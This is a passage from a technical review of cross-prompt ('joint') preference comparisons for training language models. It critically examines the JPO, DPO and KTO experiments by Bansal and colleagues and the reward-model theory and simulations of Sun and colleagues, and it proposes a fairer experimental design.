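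The 71% figure does not show that most joint judgements are like this one. It averages people and GPT-3.5 Turbo over both datasets, although the two kinds of judge produced ties in different ways. More importantly, a judge can pick a winner without having a real preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score answers on a 10-point scale and also choose between them. The scores for the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners, and on questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner often changed between repeated comparisons. How often judges agree is therefore better evidence that they can make joint comparisons than how often they pick a winner.

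### Reversals do not show that preferences depend on context

Other joint comparisons paired an answer that had won its same-prompt comparison with one that had lost. Judges preferred the earlier loser in 19% of these pairs and called a tie in 28%, so they failed to prefer the earlier winner in about 48% (the figures differ slightly due to rounding). Bansal and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that people's and AI judges' preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

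The conclusion does not follow, because a judge whose reward for each answer is fixed would also produce reversals. With such a judge, the earlier winner would lose 45% of mixed pairs in the two-prompt example, where the offset puts both of A's answers above both of B's.

Even with no offset, reversals would be common. If judges made no errors, the earlier winner would lose one mixed pair in six, as explained in the discussion of derived labels. The effect of errors can be estimated by assuming that quality follows the same normal distribution for every prompt and that judges' errors in perceiving differences in quality are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, which are not from the JPO paper, if two judges agree on 69.5% of same-prompt pairs, the earlier winner loses about 31% of mixed pairs. Adding an offset that accounts for 26% of the variance in quality, as in the HelpSteer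 ratings, raises this to 33%.

The observed reversal rate, leaving out ties, was about 27%. This matches the estimate only roughly, because the estimate ignores ties, which remove some of the closest pairs. But the judges reversed themselves no more often than people with fixed standards and ordinary errors would.

Ties were also about as common in mixed pairs (28%) as in pairs with the same earlier result (29%). If winning a same-prompt comparison meant an answer was good by a standard shared across prompts, mixed pairs should have larger gaps in quality and fewer ties. The similar rates suggest that an answer's earlier result reveals little about how it compares with answers to other prompts.

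The dog and chili judgements fit a single ranking, from best to worst: the vet, the bath, the question about chili, and the refusal. The bath answer lost on its own prompt but ranks above the chili question, which won on its own prompt. A joint comparison of those two would therefore have counted as a reversal even though nobody had changed their mind.

The annotators' written reasons are better evidence of a shift in standards. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, an answer about cooking with garlic won its same-prompt comparison because it was relevant and the other answer did not address the question. The garlic answer then lost a joint comparison with an answer about burning paper in a fireplace, and the reason given was that it only provided a few facts and did not answer the question. In another example, one summary of a post about a fiancée's lack of gifts beat another because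 it was easier to read. The losing summary then beat a summary of a different post because it gave a fuller picture of the author's feelings.

In both cases, the alternative seems to have changed what the annotator noticed. But there are few published examples, and different annotators may have written the reasons given in each format. A person can also mention different merits of an answer on different occasions without changing how good they think it is.

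### An experiment that could show context-dependence

Only a cycle in the judges' preferences would be evidence against a single reward. Let $p$, $q$ and $s$ each be a prompt with its answer, and suppose most judges prefer $p$ to $q$, most prefer $q$ to $s$, and most prefer $s$ to $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a majority prefers the prompt-answer pair with the higher reward, so this cycle would require $r_p > r_q > r_s > r_p$, which is impossible.

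One judgement per comparison is not enough to establish a cycle, because if all three pairs are equally good and the judges choose at random, a quarter of such triples will form one. With 100 judgements of each comparison, a 60% majority would be two standard errors from an even split, so a cycle with three majorities of that size would be hard to attribute to chance. A study that searched many triples would need stronger majorities or a fresh set of judgements to confirm the cycles it found.

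The most useful cycle would contain two answers to one prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and an answer $b$ to another. People might prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ side by side, yet prefer $a_2$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a_1$. A prompt offset could not explain this, because it adds the same amount to $a_1$ and $a_2$. Such a cycle would mean that switching from same-prompt to joint comparisons had changed how people rank answers to the same prompt, which is the ranking needed to train a language model.

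A weaker test doesn't need a cycle. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of the choices add up:

$$\log\frac{P(p\succ s)}{P(s\succ p)} = \log\frac{P(p\succ q)}{P(q\succ p)} + \log\frac{P(q\succ s)}{P(s\succ q)}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 73% of judges prefer $p$ to $q$ and 73% prefer $q$ to $s$, about 88% should prefer $p$ to $s$. A result of 65% would count against the model, but a single ranking could still be correct, because judges may find some comparisons harder than others.

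The JPO data can't support either test in practice. Each prompt contributed only one answer to the joint comparisons, which rules out cycles with two answers to the same prompt. The random matching also makes it very unlikely that any three prompts were all compared with one another.

### When two prompts have no common standard

Suppose that, in the earlier example from Bansal and colleagues, the answer about cooking fried rice is a good recipe and the answer about stealing a neighbour's wifi is a polite refusal. A judge who compares each answer with the best possible response to its prompt might call a tie. A judge who asks which user got more help would choose the recipe, and one who asks which answer did more to prevent harm would choose the refusal. The annotation form does not settle which standard the judge should use, because a refusal can be the right response to an instruction without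 answering it.

A judge also has to weigh help against harm when comparing the refusal with working instructions for stealing wifi, where both answer the same prompt. The language model has to make that trade-off too, since it must either help or refuse. But it never has to choose between refusing the wifi request and giving someone else a recipe.

Collecting more judgements would not solve this problem. Random errors average out, but if most judges favour recipes over refusals, a reward model will learn that bias more and more precisely. The bias would be harmless if it added the same amount to every answer to the wifi prompt, but if the model instead learned that refusals are bad, it would rank them too low on other prompts.

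The published agreement rates are weak evidence about such cases, because all the summary comparisons involve the same task and the dialogues come from the part of Anthropic's data collected for helpfulness. Comparing only similar prompts, as Bansal and colleagues suggest, would keep future data close to these conditions, but topic is not quite the right measure of similarity. "How do I reset my wifi password?" and "How do I steal my neighbour's wifi?" are close in topic, but a good answer would give instructions only for the first.

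### Ratings against rankings

Ratings of single answers can replace joint comparisons only if they reflect the same preferences as direct comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover tested whether they do, using answers to the same prompt. They had people and GPT-3.5 Turbo rate answers from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately choose between the two answers in a pair. They then converted each pair of ratings into a win or a tie.

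The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, according to the paper's tables (its introduction swaps the two figures). Most of the disagreements involve ties.

| Result from ratings and from direct choice | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in only one of them | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

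When neither the ratings nor the direct choice produced a tie, they favored opposite answers 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those rates are high, but people also disagree with one another when they use the same method. Bansal, Dang and Grover compared one person's direct choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the table shows 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and their direct choices. The two figures come from different samples, so they are not strictly comparable, but most of the apparent conflict between ratings and direct choices could be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

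The choice of method seemed to affect how trained models scored. Bansal, Dang and Grover trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its direct choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the results directly with answers from an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on direct choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A win rate based on direct comparison may therefore favour models trained on direct comparisons. This should affect JPO and DPO about equally, but it could bias a test comparing either with a method based on ratings.

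AI judges may also be easier to mislead when they see two answers at once. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that appeal to a judge without making the answer better. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. But Landesberg found that GPT-5 picked better answers when it compared them side by side than when it scored them separately. Side-by-side comparison may make a judge more sensitive to small differences, whether or not they matter. Landesberg also told GPT-5 to choose a winner unless the answers were truly indistinguishable, which may explain part of the fall in ties from about 60% to 4%.

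Answers to different prompts usually differ in subject and length, and often in tone, so a joint comparison gives the judge more irrelevant features to react to. None of these studies measured how much this affects judgments.

### Comparisons across content in other fields

Researchers who study video quality face a similar problem with offsets. If people compare only different compressed versions of the same clip, the results do not show whether one clip looks better than another. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues asked 15 people to compare videos with different content and choose the one with better quality in terms of compression artifacts. The 60 compressed videos came from five original clips. Adding these comparisons to the usual same-clip comparisons put all the clips on a common scale, narrowed the confidence intervals, and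 brought the results closer to the ratings people gave each video on its own. The researchers collected a similar number of extra same-clip comparisons as a control, which ruled out having more data as the only reason for the improvement.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation that indirect comparisons are an inefficient way to rank two answers to one prompt, because Zerman and colleagues wanted one scale for all the clips, and comparisons between clips are direct evidence for that. Their judges also had an easier task, since people know roughly what an undamaged picture looks like, whatever it shows. The nearest equivalent for language models might be to ask judges only which answer has more factual errors.

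Researchers on image quality disagree about how hard it is to compare the quality of different images. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) cites earlier research that found it about as hard as comparing versions of the same image. *Learning to Rank for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2013) argues that differences in content make images especially hard to compare when they are close in quality. It proposes that people judge only pairs with an obvious difference in quality. For language models, this would mean choosing joint comparisons by the expected gap in quality as well as by the similarity of the prompts.

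School exams are closer to the problem of comparing answers to different prompts, because judges have to weigh a good answer to a hard question against a good answer to an easier one. In *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* (2022), experienced judges compared students' scripts from different sessions of the same test. The researchers used the judgements to estimate how much harder one version was than the other, then checked this estimate against one from a statistical method. The estimates matched closely for mathematics but not for science. Possible reasons include the particular judges involved and differences in content between the science exams.

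Agreement rates alone could not have revealed the problem in science, because judges who misjudge difficulty in the same way will still agree. The JPO study has no comparable outside check. Researchers could add one for questions that a program can mark. They would fix a marking scheme in advance, then test whether joint judgements match the scheme when ranking a partly correct answer to a hard question against answers to easier ones.

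## Language models trained on joint comparisons, tested against DPO

Bansal and colleagues tested whether joint comparisons produce a better language model by training the same model separately with DPO, KTO and JPO. JPO had the highest average win rate on both of their datasets, but it had trained on about twice as many comparisons as DPO. In their more informative tests, which used similar amounts of data, joint comparisons did better on summaries but not on dialogue.

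### The main experiment

The starting point was Mistral-7B, and the experiment had four steps:

1. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on example answers, which gave them the reference model.
2. They trained copies of it with each method, using labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. DPO used the same-prompt comparisons, and JPO used these plus the joint comparisons.
3. Each trained model answered 500 unseen prompts at sampling temperatures of 0.001, 0.5 and 1.0.
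4. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each answer with the one people had preferred in the original dataset.

The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three training runs per method. The supervised fine-tuning column shows the reference model.

| Data and temperature | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO | JPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 0.001 | 46.6 | 66.5 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 0.5 | 44.9 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
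| Summaries, 1.0 | 39.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Summaries, average | 43.8 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Dialogue, 0.001 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| Dialogue, 0.5 | 56.2 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Dialogue, 1.0 | 56.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, average | 57.4 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 75.0 |

JPO beat DPO at every temperature, by an average of 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. It beat KTO by an average of 1.5 points on summaries and 3.5 on dialogue, though the two tied on summaries at a temperature of 0.5.

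For summaries, JPO trained on about 14,900 comparisons and DPO on 7,200. For dialogue, the numbers were 17,900 and 9,400. According to the first version of the paper, in which Bansal and colleagues called the method DOVE, both methods used the same batch size and number of passes through their data. JPO therefore also updated the model about twice as many times, roughly 4,700 against 2,250 for summaries. The main result shows that adding joint comparisons to an existing dataset can help, but not whether a joint comparison is worth as much as a same-prompt one.

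### Tests with similar amounts of data

Bansal and colleagues also trained one model on the joint comparisons alone, and another on a dataset the same size as DPO's, split equally between joint comparisons and same-prompt preferences. The table gives the results for summaries.

| Training data | Comparisons | Loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt only | 7,200 | DPO | 67.7 |
| Joint only | 7,700 | JPO | 71.7 |
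| Half of each | about 7,200 | JPO | 71.9 |
| All of both | 14,900 | JPO | 72.9 |

The two smaller JPO datasets, which had about as many comparisons as DPO used, gave JPO a lead of about 4 points on summaries. Doubling the data added only 1 point, so the amount of data accounts for little of the lead.

On dialogue, by contrast, joint comparisons alone scored lower than DPO, at 69% against 71.7%, with about 10% fewer comparisons. The 69% figure appears in the paper's first version. Later versions leave it out but keep the figure for summaries, and the published paper has no matched test on dialogue. Nobody has reported a half-and-half mix for dialogue, so it is unclear whether JPO's 75.0% came from combining two kinds of judgement or from having more data and more updates.

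Label quality might explain why the results differ between the datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly more consistent on joint comparisons than on same-prompt ones for summaries, but less consistent for dialogue. In both cases, the format with the more consistent labels produced the better model. With only two datasets, this could easily be a coincidence.

Another possible reason is that the joint data covered more prompts. If a judge calls a tie between two summaries of a post, that post drops out of the same-prompt data. In the joint data, each post appeared in two comparisons on average, so it could remain after one tie. If every post appeared exactly twice and ties were independent, the joint data would cover about 10,400 Reddit posts, 44% more than the 7,200 in the same-prompt data. For dialogue, it would cover about 11,400 prompts, only 21% more. This rough calculation is not from the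 paper. Wider coverage would be a real advantage of joint comparisons, but it would depend on how many same-prompt comparisons end in ties.

The joint-only model may also have learned from same-prompt judgements. Bansal and colleagues describe the supervised fine-tuning data in one passage as one randomly drawn answer to each prompt, and in another as same-prompt preference data converted into example answers. If the conversion kept the preferred answers, every model in the experiment had already learned to imitate the winners of same-prompt comparisons. The rise from 43.8% to 71.7% would still be due to the joint data, but the paper's claim that the model used no same-prompt preferences would be wrong.

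### More joint comparisons

Bansal and colleagues also trained the summarization model on different numbers of joint comparisons: 100, 1,000, 4,000 and 9,000. At a temperature of 0.001, the win rate was 42.4% with 100 comparisons and 71.7% with 9,000. Almost all of the gain came from the first 4,000.

With 100 comparisons, the model was 4 points below the reference model's 46.6%, a gap small enough to be noise. The result with 9,000 comparisons is harder to interpret because the paper lists only 7,700 joint comparisons for summaries after removing ties. The 9,000 may include comparisons that the researchers left out of the main experiment.

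There is no matching curve for DPO. If DPO had also levelled off by 4,000 comparisons, at around 67%, then training on joint data levelled off at a higher score. But if DPO was still improving at 7,200, a larger same-prompt dataset might have matched the joint result.

### How much of the lead could be chance

A win rate of about 70% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2 points. Averaging over temperatures and training runs removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from which prompts were in the test. The published version also gives the result of each run, averaged over temperatures.

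| Data and method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 64.8 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Summaries, JPO | 68.7 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Dialogue, DPO | 68.1 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Dialogue, JPO | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |

Runs of the same method differed by 4 to 7 points, as much as the methods differed from each other. If all the runs were independent, JPO's lead would be about 2 standard errors on summaries and 1.4 on dialogue. With three runs per method, a difference usually needs to be about 2.8 standard errors to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

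But the first run was the worst for both methods on both datasets. If the runs were independent, the same run would be worst in all four cases only about 4% of the time. Runs with the same number probably had something in common, such as a random seed, though Bansal and colleagues don't say whether they matched them. If they did, it makes more sense to compare the methods within each run. JPO led by 3.9, 5.3 and 6.5 points on summaries and by 3.9, 2.8 and 3.2 on dialogue, which is very unlikely to be luck in training.

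The results of the smaller tests are less certain. Bansal and colleagues say they averaged those results over the three temperatures, but they don't mention repeated runs. If 71.7% and 71.9% each came from one run, they could easily be several points off, since JPO's runs on summaries ranged from 68.7% to 75.3%.

### KTO's result and the tuning of DPO

On summaries, KTO beat DPO by 3.7 points, about 70% of JPO's lead over DPO. KTO's labels presumably came from the same-prompt comparisons, although the paper does not specify this. If so, a model can achieve most of JPO's gain over DPO without any joint judgements.

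On summaries, all the alternatives to DPO scored between 71.4% and 72.9%, whichever data they used, while DPO scored only 67.7%. Either DPO suits this task badly, or Bansal and colleagues trained it with unsuitable settings.

The researchers tried three values for JPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update: 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0005. They chose 0.00005 and used the same settings for DPO. The best value for JPO may not be the best for DPO, especially as JPO made twice as many updates. They also don't say which prompts they used for this choice. If they used the test prompts, JPO's score would be slightly inflated, because they would have picked the best of three results.

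The DPO model also trained for ten passes through 7,200 comparisons, so it could easily have overfit, memorising its training data and doing worse on new prompts. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

Other comparisons of DPO and KTO give some reason to suspect the tuning. *PORT* (2024) trained models on pairs of reasoning traces, in which the rejected trace had some of its digits changed. With extensive tuning of each method separately, DPO solved 58.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and KTO solved 54.6%. *RePO* (2025) compared a new variant of DPO with older methods in four settings. DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than KTO on AlpacaEval2 in all four, by between 0.9 and 8.7 points. (A length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.)

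However, neither study used Reddit summaries, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO. KTO's lead therefore does not prove that the DPO baseline was badly tuned. On dialogue, KTO and DPO performed equally well, so those results do not suggest a problem with DPO.

### The judge was also the labeller

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the preferred answers for training and then judged the trained models. A model could therefore raise its win rate by learning to write answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo prefers, even if people don't prefer them. This could have helped both methods, but in the main experiment JPO trained on twice as many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices as DPO did.

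The agreement rates suggest that this matters for summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo and people agreed on 63% of same-prompt comparisons. If its disagreements with people were random and equally common in the final test, even a model whose summaries people always preferred would have a win rate of only 63%. DPO, KTO and JPO all scored higher, so either the final comparisons were easier to judge or GPT-3.5 Turbo systematically favoured something about the trained models' summaries. Human judgements of a few hundred of those summaries would have helped to show which.

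Length is an obvious candidate, since Stiennon and colleagues found that preference training on the same kind of data made summaries longer. The loss can also affect length. In the *RePO* experiments, models trained with a DPO variant called CPO wrote answers about 50% longer. Bansal and colleagues report neither the length of their models' answers nor a length-controlled win rate for the two main datasets. They also don't explain how a tie with the human-preferred answer counts towards the win rate.

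### AlpacaEval2

JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval2. Bansal and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat, a collection of 200,000 conversations. They then trained it on UltraFeedback, using same-prompt comparisons for DPO and derived cross-prompt pairs for JPO, so the result does not test joint judgements.

The tuning was also uneven. Three learning rates were tried for JPO, while DPO followed a published recipe, with no separate search described. The lead is small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. If both models had win rates of about 15% without length control, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, assuming independent results. Length control changes this somewhat, but a lead of this size needs repeated runs to be convincing.

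### Replications and later use

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the JPO experiments, and later papers do not seem to have adopted JPO as a baseline. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* tested DPO variants on four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Its discussion of the results covers KTO, IPO, CPO, R-DPO and SLiC-HF, but not JPO. The survey found that some variants did best on base models and others on models already trained to follow instructions. JPO's result, which came from one starting model, may therefore not carry over to another.

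Hugging Face hosts model files from the project on its *dove checkpoints* page. It also hosts a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose page links to the paper. If these files include models trained with DPO and models trained with JPO, other researchers could attempt a replication without training anything, by having people or a newer AI judge compare the models' answers.

Researchers might also be able to tell from the trained models whether the original code masked the prompts, and so which loss the experiments tested. If the code scored the prompts, training should have made prompts whose answers won their joint comparisons more likely relative to prompts whose answers lost. A large shift of this kind would be hard to explain if the loss had ignored the prompts, but a small one would be less informative, because training on the answers also changes the probabilities of the prompts.

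### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same number of judgements and change one thing at a time. With a budget of 10,000 judgements, it could compare these five models:

| Training data | Loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 same-prompt comparisons | DPO | The baseline |
| 5,000 same-prompt and 5,000 joint comparisons | JPO | Whether joint judgements can replace half of the same-prompt ones |
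| 10,000 joint comparisons | JPO | Whether joint judgements are enough alone |
| 5,000 same-prompt comparisons and 5,000 pairs derived from them | JPO | Whether pairing answers across prompts helps without new judgements |
| Single labels from the 10,000 same-prompt comparisons | KTO | Whether a different loss gives the same gain |

The fourth model is the most important control for the second. Both train on the same number of pairs with the same loss, but the fourth uses no joint judgements. If it did just as well, the joint judgements would have added nothing that a program could not get from existing labels, and the fourth model would have needed only half the budget.

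The JPO loss reduces to DPO when the prompts are identical, so the same code could train the first four models, as long as it scored the prompts. Other researchers have isolated the effect of data similarly. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the standard DPO loss so that only the choice of pairs differed from the baseline. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared whole preference datasets under one training procedure.

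Keeping the procedure the same should mean giving each model the same number of updates and an equally thorough search for its settings, not reusing one method's best settings for the others. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), for example, trained models for 1,000 steps each, tried different learning rates and values of $\beta$, and chose between them on evaluations separate from the final ones.

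The quality gap within each pair also matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt, built preference pairs from them and trained 84 models. Pairs with small differences in reward worked poorly. Pairs usually worked best when one answer scored about two standard deviations above the prompt's average and the other about two below. Joint comparisons tend to have larger gaps because they include the prompt offset, but the model can't use that offset to improve its answers. A test should record how far each answer is from the average for its own prompt, which would require sampling and scoring some extra answers.

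The same number of judgements may cost more for one kind of comparison than for the other. If a Reddit post has 400 tokens and a summary has 40, a judge reads 480 tokens for a same-prompt comparison and 880 for a joint one, 1.8 times as many. But a developer who has to produce new answers needs two per prompt for same-prompt comparisons and only one for joint comparisons. The results should therefore also show what each model achieved for the same total cost. Ties should count towards the budget, because the developer has paid for them.

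The final evaluation would need more than 500 prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between win rates of about 70% would require around 3,700 prompts if the two models' results were independent. Testing both models on the same prompts should reduce that number. The researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds, use the same seeds for every method, and publish each run. The main judges should be people, or at least a model other than the labeller, and they should see each pair in both orders. The researchers should fix the rule for ties in advance and report the lengths of the answers.

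Dialogue would be the better task to start with. There, training on joint comparisons alone did worse than DPO, but training on both joint comparisons and same-prompt preferences did better than training on either alone. Training on an equal mix of the two, with the same total size as DPO's dataset, would show whether that gain needed twice the data.

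## Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts

A reward model can learn from joint comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without the prompt term that JPO needs. Sun and colleagues (November 2024, revised January 2025) argue that developers should collect such comparisons. In their simulations, joint comparisons produced reward models that were better at choosing between answers to the same prompt, even though the training data almost never paired such answers. But a gold reward model supplied all the labels, so it is unclear whether joint comparisons by people would work as well.

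### Order consistency

The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to predict how likely each choice is. To pick the best answer, a model only has to put the answers in the right order. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, order consistency. A learned reward $\hat r$ has this property if, for any two prompt-and-answer pairs,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

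Doubling every reward, or squeezing all of them into the range from 0 to 1, keeps the order and so keeps this property.

The condition is still stricter than Best-of-N requires, because it also covers answers to different prompts, and Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Joint comparisons help meet the full condition, but they don't necessarily help with the same-prompt part.

Since nobody observes the true order, Sun and colleagues assume an annotator picks the better answer with a probability that depends only on the gap in reward, rising from 50% towards 100% as the gap grows. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels will mostly recover the true order. The proof requires agreement on more than 85% of comparisons. If 30% of the labels are wrong by chance, even the true reward agrees with only 70% of them, so the guarantee does not apply.

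### Larger gaps and more accurate labels

Their main theorem about joint comparisons rests on the same assumption, plus the assumption that accuracy rises more and more slowly as the gap grows, which is true of the logistic function. Under these assumptions, labels for randomly chosen joint comparisons are, on average, at least as accurate as labels for same-prompt comparisons.

The proof has two steps. First, if two prompts have different average rewards, that difference tends to widen the gap between the rewards of their answers. Second, mixing prompts helps widen the gap even when the averages are equal. Suppose rewards for answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and rewards for answers to another have a standard deviation of 3. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1.41 for the first prompt and 4.24 for the second, or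 2.83 on average. If the two answers come from different prompts, the standard deviation of the difference is 3.16.

Sun and colleagues state the theorem for any symmetric distribution with a single peak. Their proof assumes that the difference between two draws has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by $\sqrt2$. Only the normal distribution has that property, so the more general claim needs a different proof.

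The normal case gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the rewards of answers to one prompt, and let $k$ be the annotator's skill. (Sun and colleagues write these as $\sigma^2$ and $\beta$, which have other meanings here.) The gap $D$ between two answers to the prompt has variance $2s^2$, and the label is correct with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(k|D|)\big], \qquad D\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,2s^2).$$

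The paper gives the accuracy as 67.5% when $k^2s^2=1$ and 72.5% when $k^2s^2=2$. The formula gives those accuracies when $k^2s^2$ is 0.5 and 1, respectively. This error does not affect the theorem.

If the prompts' average rewards vary as much as the rewards of answers to a single prompt, the variance of the reward gap between two answers is twice as large for joint comparisons as for same-prompt ones. In that case, if same-prompt labels are 67.5% accurate, labels for joint comparisons are 72.5% accurate.

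### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the idea as part of more than 12,000 training runs:

1. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, which made six base models. Each generated ten answers to every training prompt in two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each.
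2. A gold reward model scored the answers, and a simulated annotator turned the scores into 40,000 noisy comparisons, either same-prompt or joint.
3. They trained three kinds of reward model on the comparisons. All three read the same embeddings of the prompt and answer.
4. Each reward model picked the best of 500 answers to each of about 2,300 test prompts, and the gold model scored its picks.

They repeated this with five random seeds. Joint comparisons gave better results than same-prompt comparisons overall, and the paper calls the improvements substantial. It shows them in bar charts without listing the values. The charts use the gold model's reward units, which do not convert into a win rate.

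To see where the gain came from, Sun and colleagues built two artificial datasets from the ten answers to each prompt. One used the two middle-ranked answers, which are close in quality, and the other used the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked answers, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, while joint comparisons worked much better. Joint comparisons had a smaller advantage with the best and worst answers, but did no obvious harm.

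They also report that the average gap between two randomly chosen answers was similar to the gap between the two middle-ranked ones, and conclude that ordinary same-prompt data probably lacks diversity. This similarity is surprising because, for ten draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 0.25 standard deviations between the middle two, 1.13 between a random two and 3.08 between the best and worst. Random pairs should be over four times as far apart as the middle-ranked pair. Either the gold scores were far from normal, or the two gaps seemed similar only in comparison with the much larger gap between the best and worst answers.

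Joint comparisons also did better on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Both used the same gold model as Anthropic's helpfulness data, so the results on three of the four datasets depend on one gold model.

### When a more accurate label is less useful

Labels for joint comparisons can be more accurate because the comparisons are easier to judge, but a label that was nearly certain in advance provides little information about which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

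The following calculation, which is not from the paper, extends the normal case to find how often a joint label favours the answer that is better relative to its own prompt's average. Same-prompt labels are 67.5% accurate throughout.

| Share of reward variance between prompts | Accuracy of joint labels | Joint labels that favour the answer that is better for its own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 67.5% |
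| Half | 72.5% | 65% |
| Three quarters | 77.8% | 63% |

As prompts differ more, the labels become more accurate as joint judgements and less informative about the ranking that Best-of-N uses.

A 2025 follow-up by the same three researchers, *Reviving The Classics*, gives a better measure of what a comparison teaches. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features $\Phi$. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights, is

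$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i (\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^{\top}\,p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first item wins comparison $i$. A comparison is informative if the two items have different features and the outcome is still uncertain.

With a single quality feature of weight 1, two answers that differ by $d$ give information $d^2p(1-p)$. This is highest when $d$ is about 2.4 and the better answer wins 92% of the time. A same-prompt comparison with $d=1$ gives 0.20. A joint comparison could do better or worse than that:

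- If the answers differ by 3 on the same quality feature, the comparison gives 0.41, about twice as much.
- If they still differ by 1 on that feature and an unrelated offset adds the other 2, it gives 0.045, less than a quarter as much.

The reward gap is 3 in both cases, so the labels are equally accurate. Joint comparisons help if responses to different prompts differ in the same features that separate good answers from bad ones within a prompt. This is plausible for harmlessness. For example, a model might always refuse one prompt and always comply with another, and comparing those responses could teach a reward model to value refusals on a third prompt where the answers vary.

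Sun and colleagues give a similar warning in the first paper. They prove that a neural network trained on enough comparisons will recover differences in reward, but their error bound grows as the outcomes of comparisons become more certain. They therefore advise comparing items that are relatively close in reward. This advice is consistent with their argument for larger gaps only if the gaps in same-prompt data are too small.

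Changing the annotator's skill would test whether label accuracy explains the gain. Across the skill values tested, 5% to 38% of labels were wrong. By the formula for the normal case, about 30% would be wrong at $k=1$, the main setting. If joint comparisons helped mainly by making labels more accurate, the gain should mostly disappear at $k=10$, where few same-prompt labels are wrong. The appendix plots results for both settings, but the text does not compare them.

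### Classification reward models

Two of the three kinds of reward model were classifiers. They were trained on single answers, each labelled as the winner or loser of its comparison, and their predicted log-odds of winning served as the reward. One classifier was a small neural network, like the Bradley-Terry model, and the other used LightGBM, which is based on decision trees. The classifiers generally did better and were more robust to noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

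Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier's score for an answer is at least the answer's Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant, which depends on the average quality of the answers it is compared with. In random joint comparisons, those answers come from the same pool for every prompt. An answer in a same-prompt comparison is compared only with other answers to its own prompt, so the constant varies from prompt to prompt.

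The earlier two-prompt example shows the consequence. The joint scores below assume that each of A's answers meets each of B's equally often.

| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Score from same-prompt data | Score from joint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | better | 3 | 1 | 3.39 |
| A | worse | 2 | −1 | 2.40 |
| B | better | 0 | 1 | −2.40 |
| B | worse | −1 | −1 | −3.39 |

Both classifiers rank each prompt's answers correctly. The one trained on same-prompt data learns to treat the two prompts as equal, because each prompt supplies one winner and one loser however good the answers are. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data could learn any offset between the prompts.

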